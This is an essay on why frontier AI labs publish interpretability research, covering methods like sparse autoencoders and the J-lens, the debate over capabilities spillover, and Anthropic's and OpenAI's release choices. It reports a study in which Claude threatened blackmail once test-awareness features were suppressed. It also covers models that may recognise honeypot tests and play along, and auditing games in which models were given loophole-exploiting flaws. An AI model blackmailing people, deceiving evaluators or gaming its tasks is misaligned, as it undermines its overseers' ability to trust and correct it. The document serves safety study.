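# Why frontier AI labs publish interpretability research, and whether their reasons hold when rival states read it

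## What interpretability research is and what publishing it can give away

Interpretability research tries to explain an AI model's behaviour from its internal workings, whereas most testing looks at its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious branch of the field, tries to reverse-engineer the model's computation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, all do interpretability research and publish much of it. The main purpose is safety, since developers who can follow how a model arrives at its outputs are more likely to catch deception or hidden faults. But people who understand a machine can often improve it too, and competitors and foreign governments can read a published paper as easily as safety researchers can. Since at least 2018, researchers have argued over how much of this kind of work to publish.

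### Weights, activations and features

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that takes in text as numbers and outputs a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The network's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever a user types. Its activations are the intermediate results it computes as text passes through its layers, and they differ for every input. In a simple layer, the computer multiplies the incoming list of activations *a* by a table of weights *W* and applies a plain function *f*, such as one that turns negative values into zero, so the next list is *f*(*Wa*). Each entry in such a list is called a neuron.

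Engineers choose the architecture (the layout of the layers), the training data and the training algorithm, but they don't write the weights by hand. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts billions of weights to make the predictions slightly less wrong. The engineers can see every weight but cannot say what most of them are for. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei compares training to growing a plant, because his company, Anthropic, sets the conditions but the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain.

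AI models may become a way around this. *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* (Willison, 2026) describes work by Rikiya Takehi and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, interpreted and modified the raw weights of a machine-learning model written out as text. But a commercial language model has many billions of weights, far more than anyone can paste into a prompt.

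The obvious way to study a neural network is to examine its neurons one at a time. This sometimes worked in early image models. Amodei recalls a car detector that drew on wheel detectors active lower in the picture. Many other neurons seemed to respond to a jumble of things. One famous example responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to features, which are patterns of activity that can spread over many neurons and represent a recognisable concept. Anthropic found features for hedging or hesitating, and for genres of music that express discontent.

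The usual explanation for the jumble is superposition. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 contributors, describes this as the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, as long as each feature is active only rarely. For example, each state of a two-neuron network is a point on a plane, and three features can be represented by three directions on that plane, at 120 degrees to one another. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the right answer. If two features are active together at strength 1, they interfere, and each measures only ½. The packing works as long as features seldom coincide, but it means that each neuron helps represent several features.

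A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to undo the packing. An encoder turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *f*, and a decoder approximately rebuilds *x* from *f*. A common version minimises ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁, where *x̂* is the rebuilt list and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term penalises rebuilding errors, and the second penalises having many entries of *f* active. Because only a few entries can be active at a time, each tends to represent one concept. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized commercial model, and suspects that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. The method also loses a lot of the information in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4, run on activations rebuilt by a 16-million-feature autoencoder,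 predicted only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

A circuit is a set of connected features or components that together carry out one step of a computation. Amodei's example is the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature through a circuit for location, and another circuit activates "Austin" once "Texas" and "capital" are both present. "Texas" appears in neither the question nor the answer, so someone reading only the text would have to guess the intermediate step.

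It is unclear, however, how much real models rely on superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata argues that the field misread its own textbook cases, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open model, about 90% of neurons (strictly, of their "poles") have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. In this account, a neuron that seems to have unrelated jobs has usually extended its original one. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself". Reception has been mixed. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review, relays the view of Chris Potts of Stanford University that the essay is little more than a hunch, and an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner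 workings of top models. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) has since reported systematic tests in which neurons were sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Cammarata is a co-author, and the whole team works at the same startup, Goodfire, so this is not yet an outside check. If neurons can be interpreted directly, anyone who holds a model's weights can study them without first training an autoencoder, and a published idea gives away more of the method than it used to.

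### What a lab can publish

"Publishing interpretability research" covers at least five things, and a lab can release some of them and keep the others.

Ideas are the easiest thing for others to take from a paper. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For every word in a model's vocabulary, the method finds the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. It finds these patterns by averaging how a small change in the activations would alter later output, over many positions in many texts. Researchers can then see which words are "present" inside the model at a given moment. Someone who understands the method can rebuild it. One contributor to the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, meaning one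 whose weights anyone can download.

A lab can also publish a finding about one model. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider" partway through the processing, though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped that pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In another experiment, they suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to suspecting a test ("fake", "fictional"), and the model sometimes threatened blackmail in a scenario where it had never done so before. These findings are about Claude, and another company would have to check whether they carry over to its own model.

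Next, a lab can publish its code. This saves readers the work of turning a description into something that runs, including making all the small choices that papers leave out, though it adds no new understanding. Anthropic released code for the J-lens along with the paper.

Trained tools save users even more, because users don't have to pay for the computing needed to train them. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens that discards the noisiest data before averaging. They released the code, a set of finished lenses and a demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Anyone who builds on an open model can immediately use a tool made for it.

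A tool trained for a lab's own commercial model would be of little direct use to anyone who had not also obtained the model's weights. Outsiders who use Claude, for example, send text and get text back, but never see the activations that an autoencoder for Claude would work on. Some tools are even harder to release because they are modified copies of the model itself. For its natural language autoencoders, Anthropic trained one copy of Claude to describe Claude's activations in words, and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. Instead of those copies, Anthropic released the code, versions of the tool trained for popular open models, and an interactive site for exploring them.

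### How a safety result can help capabilities

A capabilities externality is the unintended help that safety research gives to people building more powerful AI. In interpretability research, some of this help is intended. Sharkey and colleagues name better network design as one purpose of understanding networks, and they hope the research will also help people run models faster, select better training data and monitor models for dangerous behaviour.

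In 2023, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, two AI safety researchers, described three routes by which interpretability research could make models more capable. The shortest is a direct insight, where the interpretability result is itself an improvement. For example, a change meant to make a network easier to read might also make it more capable. Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make networks more interpretable that had done so. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts defines the field more loosely, including even ad hoc analysis of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other parts of a text. Potts credits sustained study of attention with numerous fundamental improvements.

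A result can also motivate someone else's new design, even if it doesn't describe that design. For example, Anthropic studied induction heads, which are components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. By 2023, two capabilities papers had cited this work as a core motivation.

The remaining route is faster iteration. Suppose a developer wants to give a model some property through fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose. With a tool that reliably shows whether the model has learned the relevant concept, or which circuit produces the behaviour, the developer can drop failed attempts early and correct the others. The same team can then run more experiments in a month, even if the published research gives it no new ideas about AI.

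These routes depend on different kinds of output. An idea in a paper is enough to inspire a new architecture, so withholding the code would hardly slow that down. Faster debugging requires working software, so code and trained tools matter much more there, most of all to developers working on the model the tools were built for. A finding alone, such as the spider example, gives a rival engineer little to act on unless it points to something general about how such networks compute.

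### Byrnes's distinction and Olah's reply

In 2019 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, distinguished between understanding the weights and activations of a particular trained model and understanding why a given architecture, learning algorithm and set of training settings is a good choice for a task. He thought that knowledge of the trained model was great for safety, while knowledge of why designs work did a lot for capabilities and not much for safety. He also expected the field to make progress on designs anyway, while the study of trained models would need people to champion it. If the two kinds of knowledge can be separated that cleanly, labs don't need to worry much about publishing studies of trained models.

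Chris Olah, who then led interpretability work at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, replied that many people expect the first kind of understanding to drive the second. Olah pointed out that most machine-learning experiments yield only one or two bits of information, such as whether the error went up or down. A researcher who understood the resulting model might learn orders of magnitude more from each experiment. Olah gave the example of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model in which the neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature all form in one specific place. That suggests adding neurons there to make a model handle curvature better.

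Olah did not think this had been useful yet. While the interpretability team was working out where extra neurons might help, someone else added layers at random, tried a dozen other tweaks and got much better results. Olah had also asked respected researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all wanted steps they could take to improve their models. Olah concluded that once the field could offer those steps, it would grow quickly and also start to help capabilities.

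Cammarata's essay describes the reverse case, in which engineering work helped interpretability. Engineers had changed network architectures to help deep layers learn better. When Cammarata applied such changes to InceptionV1, the share of readable neurons in its last layer rose from almost zero to 99–100%, with the same model size and training data. This is one researcher's count on one image model, but it fits Olah's suspicion better than Byrnes's clean division, because knowing why a design works mattered for reading the trained model.

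### The dispute in outline

In 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, adopted a policy of keeping its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Olah accepted in 2019 that interpretability would probably speed up capabilities but bet that the benefits would outweigh this, according to a summary of his views that he endorsed. In 2023 Hobbhahn and Chan proposed judging each result by its likely effects and choosing its audience accordingly. In 2025 Amodei called for the whole scientific community to work on interpretability and, in the same essay, for export controls on chips to China. That December, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve more directly. Anthropic published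 the J-lens in July 2026, and Cammarata's essay followed in October. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire by November about an acquisition or partnership, and OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. On 3 December Lindsey (2026) reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had also shifted towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

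## Anthropic's case for publishing

Anthropic's argument for publishing is older than the company. In 2019, while Chris Olah was still at OpenAI, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who has since joined Anthropic, wrote up Olah's views after long conversations with him. Olah called the write-up pretty accurate, but warned that some of his colleagues disagreed with him about safety and strategy. Near the end, Hubinger raised the objection that interpretability research might speed up capabilities. Olah thought it probably did, and most of what Anthropic has since said on the subject builds on his reasons for going ahead anyway.

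### Olah's bet on timing

The bet depended on whether deliberate design or trial and error was the better way to improve a model. In deliberate design, engineers work out why a network behaves as it does and use that understanding to change it. They had partly automated trial and error through neural architecture search, where a program tries many network layouts and keeps the ones that score best. If deliberate design works better, interpretability speeds up capabilities, but researchers also shift towards building systems they understand. Olah expected that shift to help a great deal with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. If deliberate design can't compete, interpretability loses one of its benefits, but it doesn't speed up capabilities either.

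Part of the expected benefit was a change in what engineers regard as normal. Olah compared machine learning to building bridges by piling up wood. Builders who have never known another method see little to worry about in a bigger bridge, but once they have seen a proper structural analysis of one bridge, they notice when the next one lacks it. Similarly, if engineers routinely understood part of each model, the parts they didn't understand would start to alarm them.

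Even if deliberate design failed, developers could still audit a model before releasing it. They would inspect what it had learned, and if they found something dangerous, they could discard the model and train another. Olah's team measured its progress with a game. One researcher altered a network, for example so that it labelled any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another then had to find the change from the network's internals, without looking at the cases it got wrong. Hubinger added that such audits help most while the model isn't actively trying to fool the tools.

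The case for publishing depends heavily on whether interpretability improves safety before it accelerates capabilities. In the discussion under Hubinger's post, Olah said he expected significant safety benefits first, and thought some had already arrived. He reasoned that trial and error was so far ahead as a way to design models that interpretability would need lots of progress to compete seriously with it. The best candidate he knew for a capabilities success was work on checkerboard artifacts, the grid patterns that image-generating networks can leave in their pictures. Even that work, he said, helped less with benchmark scores than with getting models to do what people wanted. He would be "a bit more cautious" about making this argument if interpretability already seemed to be accelerating capabilities.

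Olah deserves credit for naming a condition under which he would change his mind, but the condition is hard to act on. A lab that sees acceleration can stop publishing, but it can't take back papers already released. The evidence is also likely to arrive late, because a developer who gets a real advantage from someone else's paper has good reason to keep quiet about it. Olah's approach works fairly well if interpretability helps capabilities a little more with each new paper, but badly if a result that has been public for years suddenly becomes useful.

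Olah's two cases also leave out the intermediate possibilities. One commenter described a possible case in which theorists explain why the best current models work, and experimenters use the explanations to drop unpromising options and search the rest faster. The experimenters end up with better models, which they still found largely by trial and error and still don't understand. Another commenter worried that partial understanding might be more dangerous than none, if it was enough to build something powerful but not enough to make it safe. A third replied that this was too clever. In most of engineering, this commenter argued, people who understand their parts build things that do what they want, and an argument that needs several further steps to reach the opposite conclusion deserves less weight.

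That reply seems hasty. The first commenter's story needs only one more step, where engineers use explanations to narrow their search. Olah himself had found that nearly all the leading researchers he asked wanted that kind of help.

Hubinger gave a different defence, which doesn't depend on safety gains coming first. There are many possible routes to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), and some are faster or easier to align than others. Hubinger argued that research into how models work opens up more routes that are easier to align, which may be faster or slower than the existing ones. If developers are going to take the fastest route whatever the danger, making that route safer is a gain even if AGI arrives sooner. Hubinger was only guessing that the new routes would be safer, and said it was unclear by how much. The size of the difference matters because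 an earlier arrival leaves less time for every other kind of safety work, so a route that is much faster but only slightly safer could easily be worse overall.

Both defences assume that interpretability keeps working as models improve. Olah expected it to get easier for a while, because he had found that stronger image models tended to have crisper concepts. He suspected that weak models rely on confused concepts because they lack the capacity for the right ones. He expected the trend to reverse around human level, as models began to use concepts that were still crisp but alien to people. If he is right, the safety benefits last about as long as people most need them, though perhaps not much longer. When other researchers doubted that very strong interpretability was possible, Olah replied that in 2013 nobody had expected anyone to understand image models as well as his team now did.

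### Why the plan needed readers

The last part of Hubinger's write-up gives the most direct reason for publishing, which is to change the field of machine learning. In 2019, researchers mainly competed for the best score on standard tests. Olah wanted researchers to make better models by understanding the ones they had, and he wanted a large share of them to only gather facts about models, such as by cataloguing the circuits that turn up in many different networks.

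Olah hoped to persuade some existing researchers to work on interpretability. The field still had plenty of easy discoveries left, and it gave people without much computing power a way to stay relevant when only a few labs could train the largest models. But universities hired and promoted people for conference papers that set new records, which a careful study of one network doesn't do. Olah had founded an academic journal, *Distill*, partly so that the kind of research he wanted to see could earn conventional academic credit.

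He also hoped to bring in neuroscientists and systems biologists, who spend their careers tracing pathways through systems nobody designed. He thought they would find experiments easier to run on neural networks, and would find funding.

A lab can audit its own models in secret, but it can't change a field without publishing. If all the results are internal, biologists can't move into the subject and students have nothing to build on. This part of Olah's plan depended on publication, and a policy of secrecy would have ended it however good the private results were.

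### Three kinds of research

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, an essay dated 8 March 2023, sorts the company's research into three kinds. "Capabilities" research makes models better at tasks in general, for instance by making them more efficient. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless. An example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. "Alignment science" tests whether models really are aligned and how far the training methods can be trusted. Anthropic likens alignment capabilities research to a blue team, which builds defences, and alignment science to a red team, which looks for holes in them.

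Anthropic says it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it does not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It delayed releasing Claude for the same reason. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and deployed it only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

Anthropic classes interpretability as alignment science because testing alone may not show whether a model is aligned. If its training methods appear to work well and a model passes even very hard tests, including "honeypot" tests that tempt it to misbehave when it seems safe to do so, then either the model is aligned or it is capable enough to recognise the tests and play along. These two cases look the same from outside, though they are close to the best and worst situations a developer could face. Anthropic wrote that telling them apart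 seemed nearly impossible with other approaches, and "merely very difficult" with interpretability. It called mechanistic interpretability a big, risky bet, and hoped it would eventually let people check a model for unsafe parts, much as they review a program's code before running it.

In the essay, Anthropic's plans for its results, and so its reasons for publishing them, also depend on how hard alignment turns out to be. If alignment takes a lot of work but is achievable, Anthropic sees its main contribution as finding safe training methods and spreading them. If alignment is close to impossible, the company's role is to gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm", so that others join in preventing dangerous AI. In the online discussion of the essay, Olah said that views inside the company averaged out to a nearly even spread across the possibilities, and that its interpretability work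 deliberately targeted the pessimistic ones. If that work succeeded, he said, it could show the company which situation it was in and give the world compelling evidence.

Anthropic also has a case for publishing that is separate from the argument about timing and in some ways stronger. If it finds that a model is secretly deceptive, it can persuade governments and competitors only by showing them the finding and enough of the method for them to believe it. Amodei made a related point in 2025. He doubted that companies could slow down, even within democratic countries, given the money at stake. But he thought it might just be possible if truly compelling evidence of danger emerged, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence. This argument supports publishing alarming findings and well-tested detection methods, but it gives little reason to publish a paper on how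 a small model matches rhymes, unless that paper helps to establish the method.

Outsiders also have few other ways to learn about the strongest models. They can't see Claude's activations, so they depend on what Anthropic releases to understand its inner workings. In a footnote, Anthropic cites the need for access to models' internals as a reason to build large models itself.

### Case-by-case review

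Anthropic sorted its research by purpose, which is a poor guide to its effects. A study meant to reveal deception could also teach a rival how to build a better network. One reader raised this problem in the same discussion, taking the essay to mean that Anthropic would publish everything except capabilities research and asking whether the line should be more nuanced. The reader pointed out that RLHF counted as alignment work but had made chatbots far more useful, and that Anthropic had itself held Claude back. The reader's other example was Hyena, a new network architecture from Stanford whose developers had credited mechanistic interpretability as an inspiration. The reader suggested that Anthropic should perhaps keep more interpretability research private.

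Olah replied that the company did not consider any research area "blanket safe to publish". It judged each release by weighing the expected benefit to safety against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and it had a formal review for difficult cases involving infohazards, meaning information that does harm by spreading. He declined to say in detail what the company regarded as safe to publish, because he didn't think doing so would be responsible.

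Anthropic's stated policy was already more cautious in March 2023 than the three categories suggest. It doesn't exempt interpretability, and being about safety isn't enough to get a paper published. But Olah described only the procedure, not who sits on the review, how the company estimates the benefits and risks of publishing, or how often it withholds something. Some of this reticence is reasonable, since a detailed list of what is too dangerous to publish would show competitors where to look. Still, without these details, outsiders can't tell whether the company is being careful or just doing what suits it.

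In 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows the safety practices of AI companies, complained that Anthropic seemed to have no commitment to publish its safety research. He counted only about five papers that year from a very large safety team. In interviews, Daniela Amodei, the company's president, had said "we publish our safety research", and Olah had said they didn't want to hoard safety knowledge. Stein-Perlman pointed out that Olah's written statement promised less. It implies that a paper must do more good than harm before Anthropic will release it, but does not commit the company to releasing every paper that meets that standard. He thought that holding back commercially useful safety work was consistent with a company whose priority was to win the race.

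Others offered less damning explanations. Research on how to break a model's safeguards can help attackers, so a safety team could be busy and still have little it ought to publish. One person had heard that Anthropic was short of people with enough context and discretion to evaluate papers that were probably fine but not obviously so. If that is right, case-by-case review delays harmless work along with the dangerous work, and some researchers may decide that getting approval isn't worth the trouble. Stein-Perlman also suggested that Anthropic could partly solve the problem by sharing some techniques privately with other labs, which would give up commercial advantage but avoid most of the other risks of publication.

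### Amodei's appeal to competitors

By 2025 the company's case had become more urgent. Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. But he thought AI systems equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic aimed to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. If AI advanced that quickly, the research would probably be late unless many more people worked on it.

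Anthropic has had some early practical success with interpretability. In a version of Olah's auditing game, one team deliberately gave a language model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, though it doesn't show that those teams needed the tools to find the flaw.

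Amodei therefore urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability. He also encouraged academics and independent researchers to work on it, since many parts of the subject can be studied without huge amounts of computing, and he singled out neuroscientists, as Olah had six years before. He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that companies could learn from one another. These disclosures would show whether a lab uses its own methods when it decides to release a model, which research papers often leave out.

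In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", especially in industries where customers will pay for explanations. Some lenders, for instance, can't use an opaque model to assess mortgages, because the law requires them to explain their decisions. He told competitors they should invest more in interpretability too if they didn't want Anthropic to have this advantage.

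The taunt is a good strategy for getting rivals to spend money on safety, but it is an awkward argument for publishing, because Anthropic can't keep a unique advantage for long in a method that everyone can read about. Perhaps the company can publish the science and keep the products, as drug companies publish basic biology while guarding their own compounds. That works while the papers are far from anything a customer would buy. But Anthropic's interpretability team has been shifting towards work that is useful within months, and giving away its methods would cost the company more as they get closer to a working product. Amodei invites everyone to do interpretability research, but his appeal doesn't commit Anthropic to sharing its own.

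He also supported export controls on chips to China, partly to give interpretability more time to mature, so he evidently saw no contradiction between publishing research and restricting chips.

### What Anthropic has released

Anthropic has continued to publish. On 30 November 2026, its interpretability team's web page listed 35 articles, including work on the workspace inside Claude, on translating Claude's activations into text, and on emotion concepts. Anthropic says there that the research is meant to explain models' behaviour and find problems that are hard to see from outside, such as a model whose stated reasoning differs from what it is doing. The page has no rule for what the team publishes, so Olah's 2023 reply is still the clearest account of how the company decides.

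In 2025 the company open-sourced tools for tracing circuits, the method that revealed the hidden "Texas" step in the question about Dallas. Its 2026 releases have mostly combined findings about Claude with tools that other people can run on open-weight models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) shows how far one such release goes. It introduces an interactive tool of the same name for studying attention heads, the family of components that includes induction heads. It can be hard to tell what a head does, because one that seems to have a single job in a narrow experiment often turns out to do something broader, or several unrelated things, in ordinary text.

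The findings are detailed. In Claude Haiku 3.5, the team studied an attention head that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. The same head also joins the pieces of long words and connects the two parts of a year, since the model receives 1776 as "1" followed by "776". When the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that neither of their usual ways of viewing the head had shown.

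Another head appears to detect the odd one out. The team wrote 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were all in one country when one of them was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any of the correct ones. The researchers traced this to the head's weights, which reverse the normal similarity between a country and its cities, but they think they have explained only part of what the head does with places.

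Safety researchers can learn a lot from findings like these about how far to trust a simple label on a component. A rival engineer probably couldn't use the odd-one-out head to build a better model. Haiku 3.5 was also a small model and about 18 months old when the paper appeared, so the results revealed little about Anthropic's best systems.

The software release was more selective. HeadVis has three parts: a visual interface, a script that precomputes statistics about each head, and a server that answers new queries. Luger and colleagues released the interface and a specification of how it connects to the other two. They put results online for every head in Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, but for only a subset of the heads in Haiku 3.5, with stored analyses of a few examples. Users of the open version can't enter their own sentence to see how a head responds, or rank all the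 heads by how strongly they connect two chosen words. The researchers had relied on both functions to understand the odd-one-out head.

At least some of these gaps, those in the code, seem to be more for convenience than for secrecy. The researchers suggest that readers give Claude the repository and have it write the missing parts for their own models. A competent team could presumably do that quickly, so the omission protects very little. The limits on Claude matter more, because outsiders can check the whole method on Gemma, but for Haiku they can only look through a selection of results and must take Anthropic's word for the rest.

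This arrangement serves most of the company's stated aims. Students and academics get working tools, and other labs can apply the methods to their own models. The arrangement does less to support the argument about evidence. If Anthropic announced that it had found deception inside its newest model, outsiders could test the technique on other models, but they couldn't repeat the finding unless the company gave them special access.

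### What Anthropic holds back

Anthropic's treatment of a different kind of information shows more clearly what it won't share. In 2026 it gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, unusually deep access to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from the main stages of training, the computing power spent on each, test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times.

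Much of the support for that conclusion is missing from the public version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR freely share METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found it hard to even describe some of the redactions without revealing what they covered. Mowshowitz reports that the redacted material included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears on whether the speed-up will continue.

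Anthropic applied to a report about risk the same reason it had given in 2023 for not publishing capabilities research. So, as Olah had said, the company doesn't treat the label "safety" as decisive. Whether it publishes something seems to depend on what a competitor would learn. It will publish a good deal about how a finished model represents a country or a rhyme, but it guards information about how it trains models, how it divides its computing power and how well its research is going.

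This is close to the distinction Byrnes made in 2019 between understanding a trained model and understanding why a design works. Olah replied that many people expect understanding trained models to lead to understanding designs, though he was unsure how much it would help in practice. If those people are right, some interpretability results should be guarded rather than published. Those are presumably the difficult cases that go to infohazard review.

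The redactions also show how this kind of caution can leave readers less informed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a report on the risks of Anthropic's models that the company issued in public and private versions in August 2026. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

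The difference matters because Anthropic had set itself an early-warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Readers of the public version had much less information to judge this themselves.

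Anthropic may sincerely want to avoid speeding up a dangerous race, but whatever its motives, the redactions also protect its commercial position, because information that could accelerate other developers could help them catch up with the company. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all, and supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version.

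METR at least had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something, and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Olah mentions no outsider with that right in his account of the infohazard review. When Anthropic holds back an interpretability paper, the public generally won't know that the paper exists, let alone whether the company thought it too dangerous or too valuable to share.

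## OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's case for publishing

Olah made his bet on interpretability while at OpenAI, but the company makes a simpler case in its official documents. In its 2018 Charter, written when it was publishing most of its AI research, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", and that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. It also promised to push the rest of the AI community to adopt safety research, because it feared that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) would become a race without time for adequate precautions. OpenAI said it would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and would help it instead.

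OpenAI's Charter aims to share safety precautions with rivals without helping them develop AI faster. That works when research clearly helps with only safety or only speed. Interpretability research can help with both, and the Charter has no rule for such papers. OpenAI also said it expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns, and didn't mention competition.

Four years later, in *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), OpenAI added the condition that it would share alignment research openly "when it's safe to do so". It wanted to be transparent about how well its techniques worked, and it wanted every AGI developer to use the best ones available. OpenAI didn't explain how it would decide what was safe, and an example in the same essay shows why that is difficult. People preferred InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, to a model 100 times larger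 that lacked this training, and the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power used to pretrain GPT-3. OpenAI presented this as alignment research, but a competitor who copied it would also get a much better product for very little money.

OpenAI admitted in 2022 that it was underinvesting in interpretability. Its main releases on the subject came over the next three years.

### What OpenAI released

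In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4, then the company's best model, to study the neurons of GPT-2, a far weaker model with public weights. GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activity and wrote a short explanation of what the neuron responded to. It then predicted the neuron's activity from the explanation alone, and a score measured how closely the predictions matched the real activity.

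Most of the explanations of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons were bad, and only a little over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI published them all anyway, with their scores, tools for browsing them, and code for running the method through its commercial service. It hoped that other researchers would find ways to write better explanations. Readers got a complete but unreliable catalogue of an old model's neurons. They had to pay to use GPT-4, which wrote the explanations, and learned nothing about its neurons. But the technique worked poorly on larger models, so OpenAI may have had little to withhold.

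*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes autoencoders that OpenAI trained on both GPT-2 small and GPT-4, so readers can compare what the company did with the two.

Gao and colleagues published their method in detail. Instead of using the usual penalty on active features, which also shrinks their activity towards zero, they kept only the *k* most active features for each input. They also described two fixes for "dead" features, which stop responding to anything during training. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the features in their tests died. With the fixes, only 7% were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features. For comparison, they cite an Anthropic autoencoder with 34 million features, of which only 12 million were alive. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet probably refers to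 that autoencoder.

Gao and colleagues also published measurements from GPT-4. For an autoencoder with *n* features, the text needed to finish training grew roughly as *n*^0.65, so doubling the number of features took about 57% more text. OpenAI wrote in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) that fully mapping a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features. Gao and colleagues say the trend must break at some point, but if it held, going from 16 million features to a billion would take nearly 15 times as much text and an autoencoder more than 60 times as large. Few universities could pay for that, even with the published method.

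OpenAI released a full suite of trained autoencoders for GPT-2 small, along with the code for using them. It kept the 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4 and instead released a website where people could look up features and read passages that activated them. One feature responds to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed. In its announcement, OpenAI says the release should make it easier for researchers to train autoencoders at scale, but gives no reason for treating the two models differently.

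One possible reason is that the GPT-4 autoencoder would have revealed how wide GPT-4 was, which OpenAI had not published. An autoencoder's first table of weights has *n* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the length of the list of activations it reads, so anyone who downloaded the GPT-4 version could learn the width by counting the columns. The measurements in the paper reveal much less, because Gao and colleagues scaled the errors against a simple baseline before reporting them.

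OpenAI shared more of its next large project. Researchers usually train an ordinary network and then try to interpret it. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) instead describes language models that OpenAI trained to keep most of their weights at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers then cut the model down to the smallest circuit that could still do the task.

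One task was to close a piece of text in Python code with the right quotation mark, single or double. The tiny circuit for this starts with two neurons in the first layer, which detect a quotation mark and its type. Several layers later, an attention operation finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the full model fails at the task when they delete the circuit's few connections.

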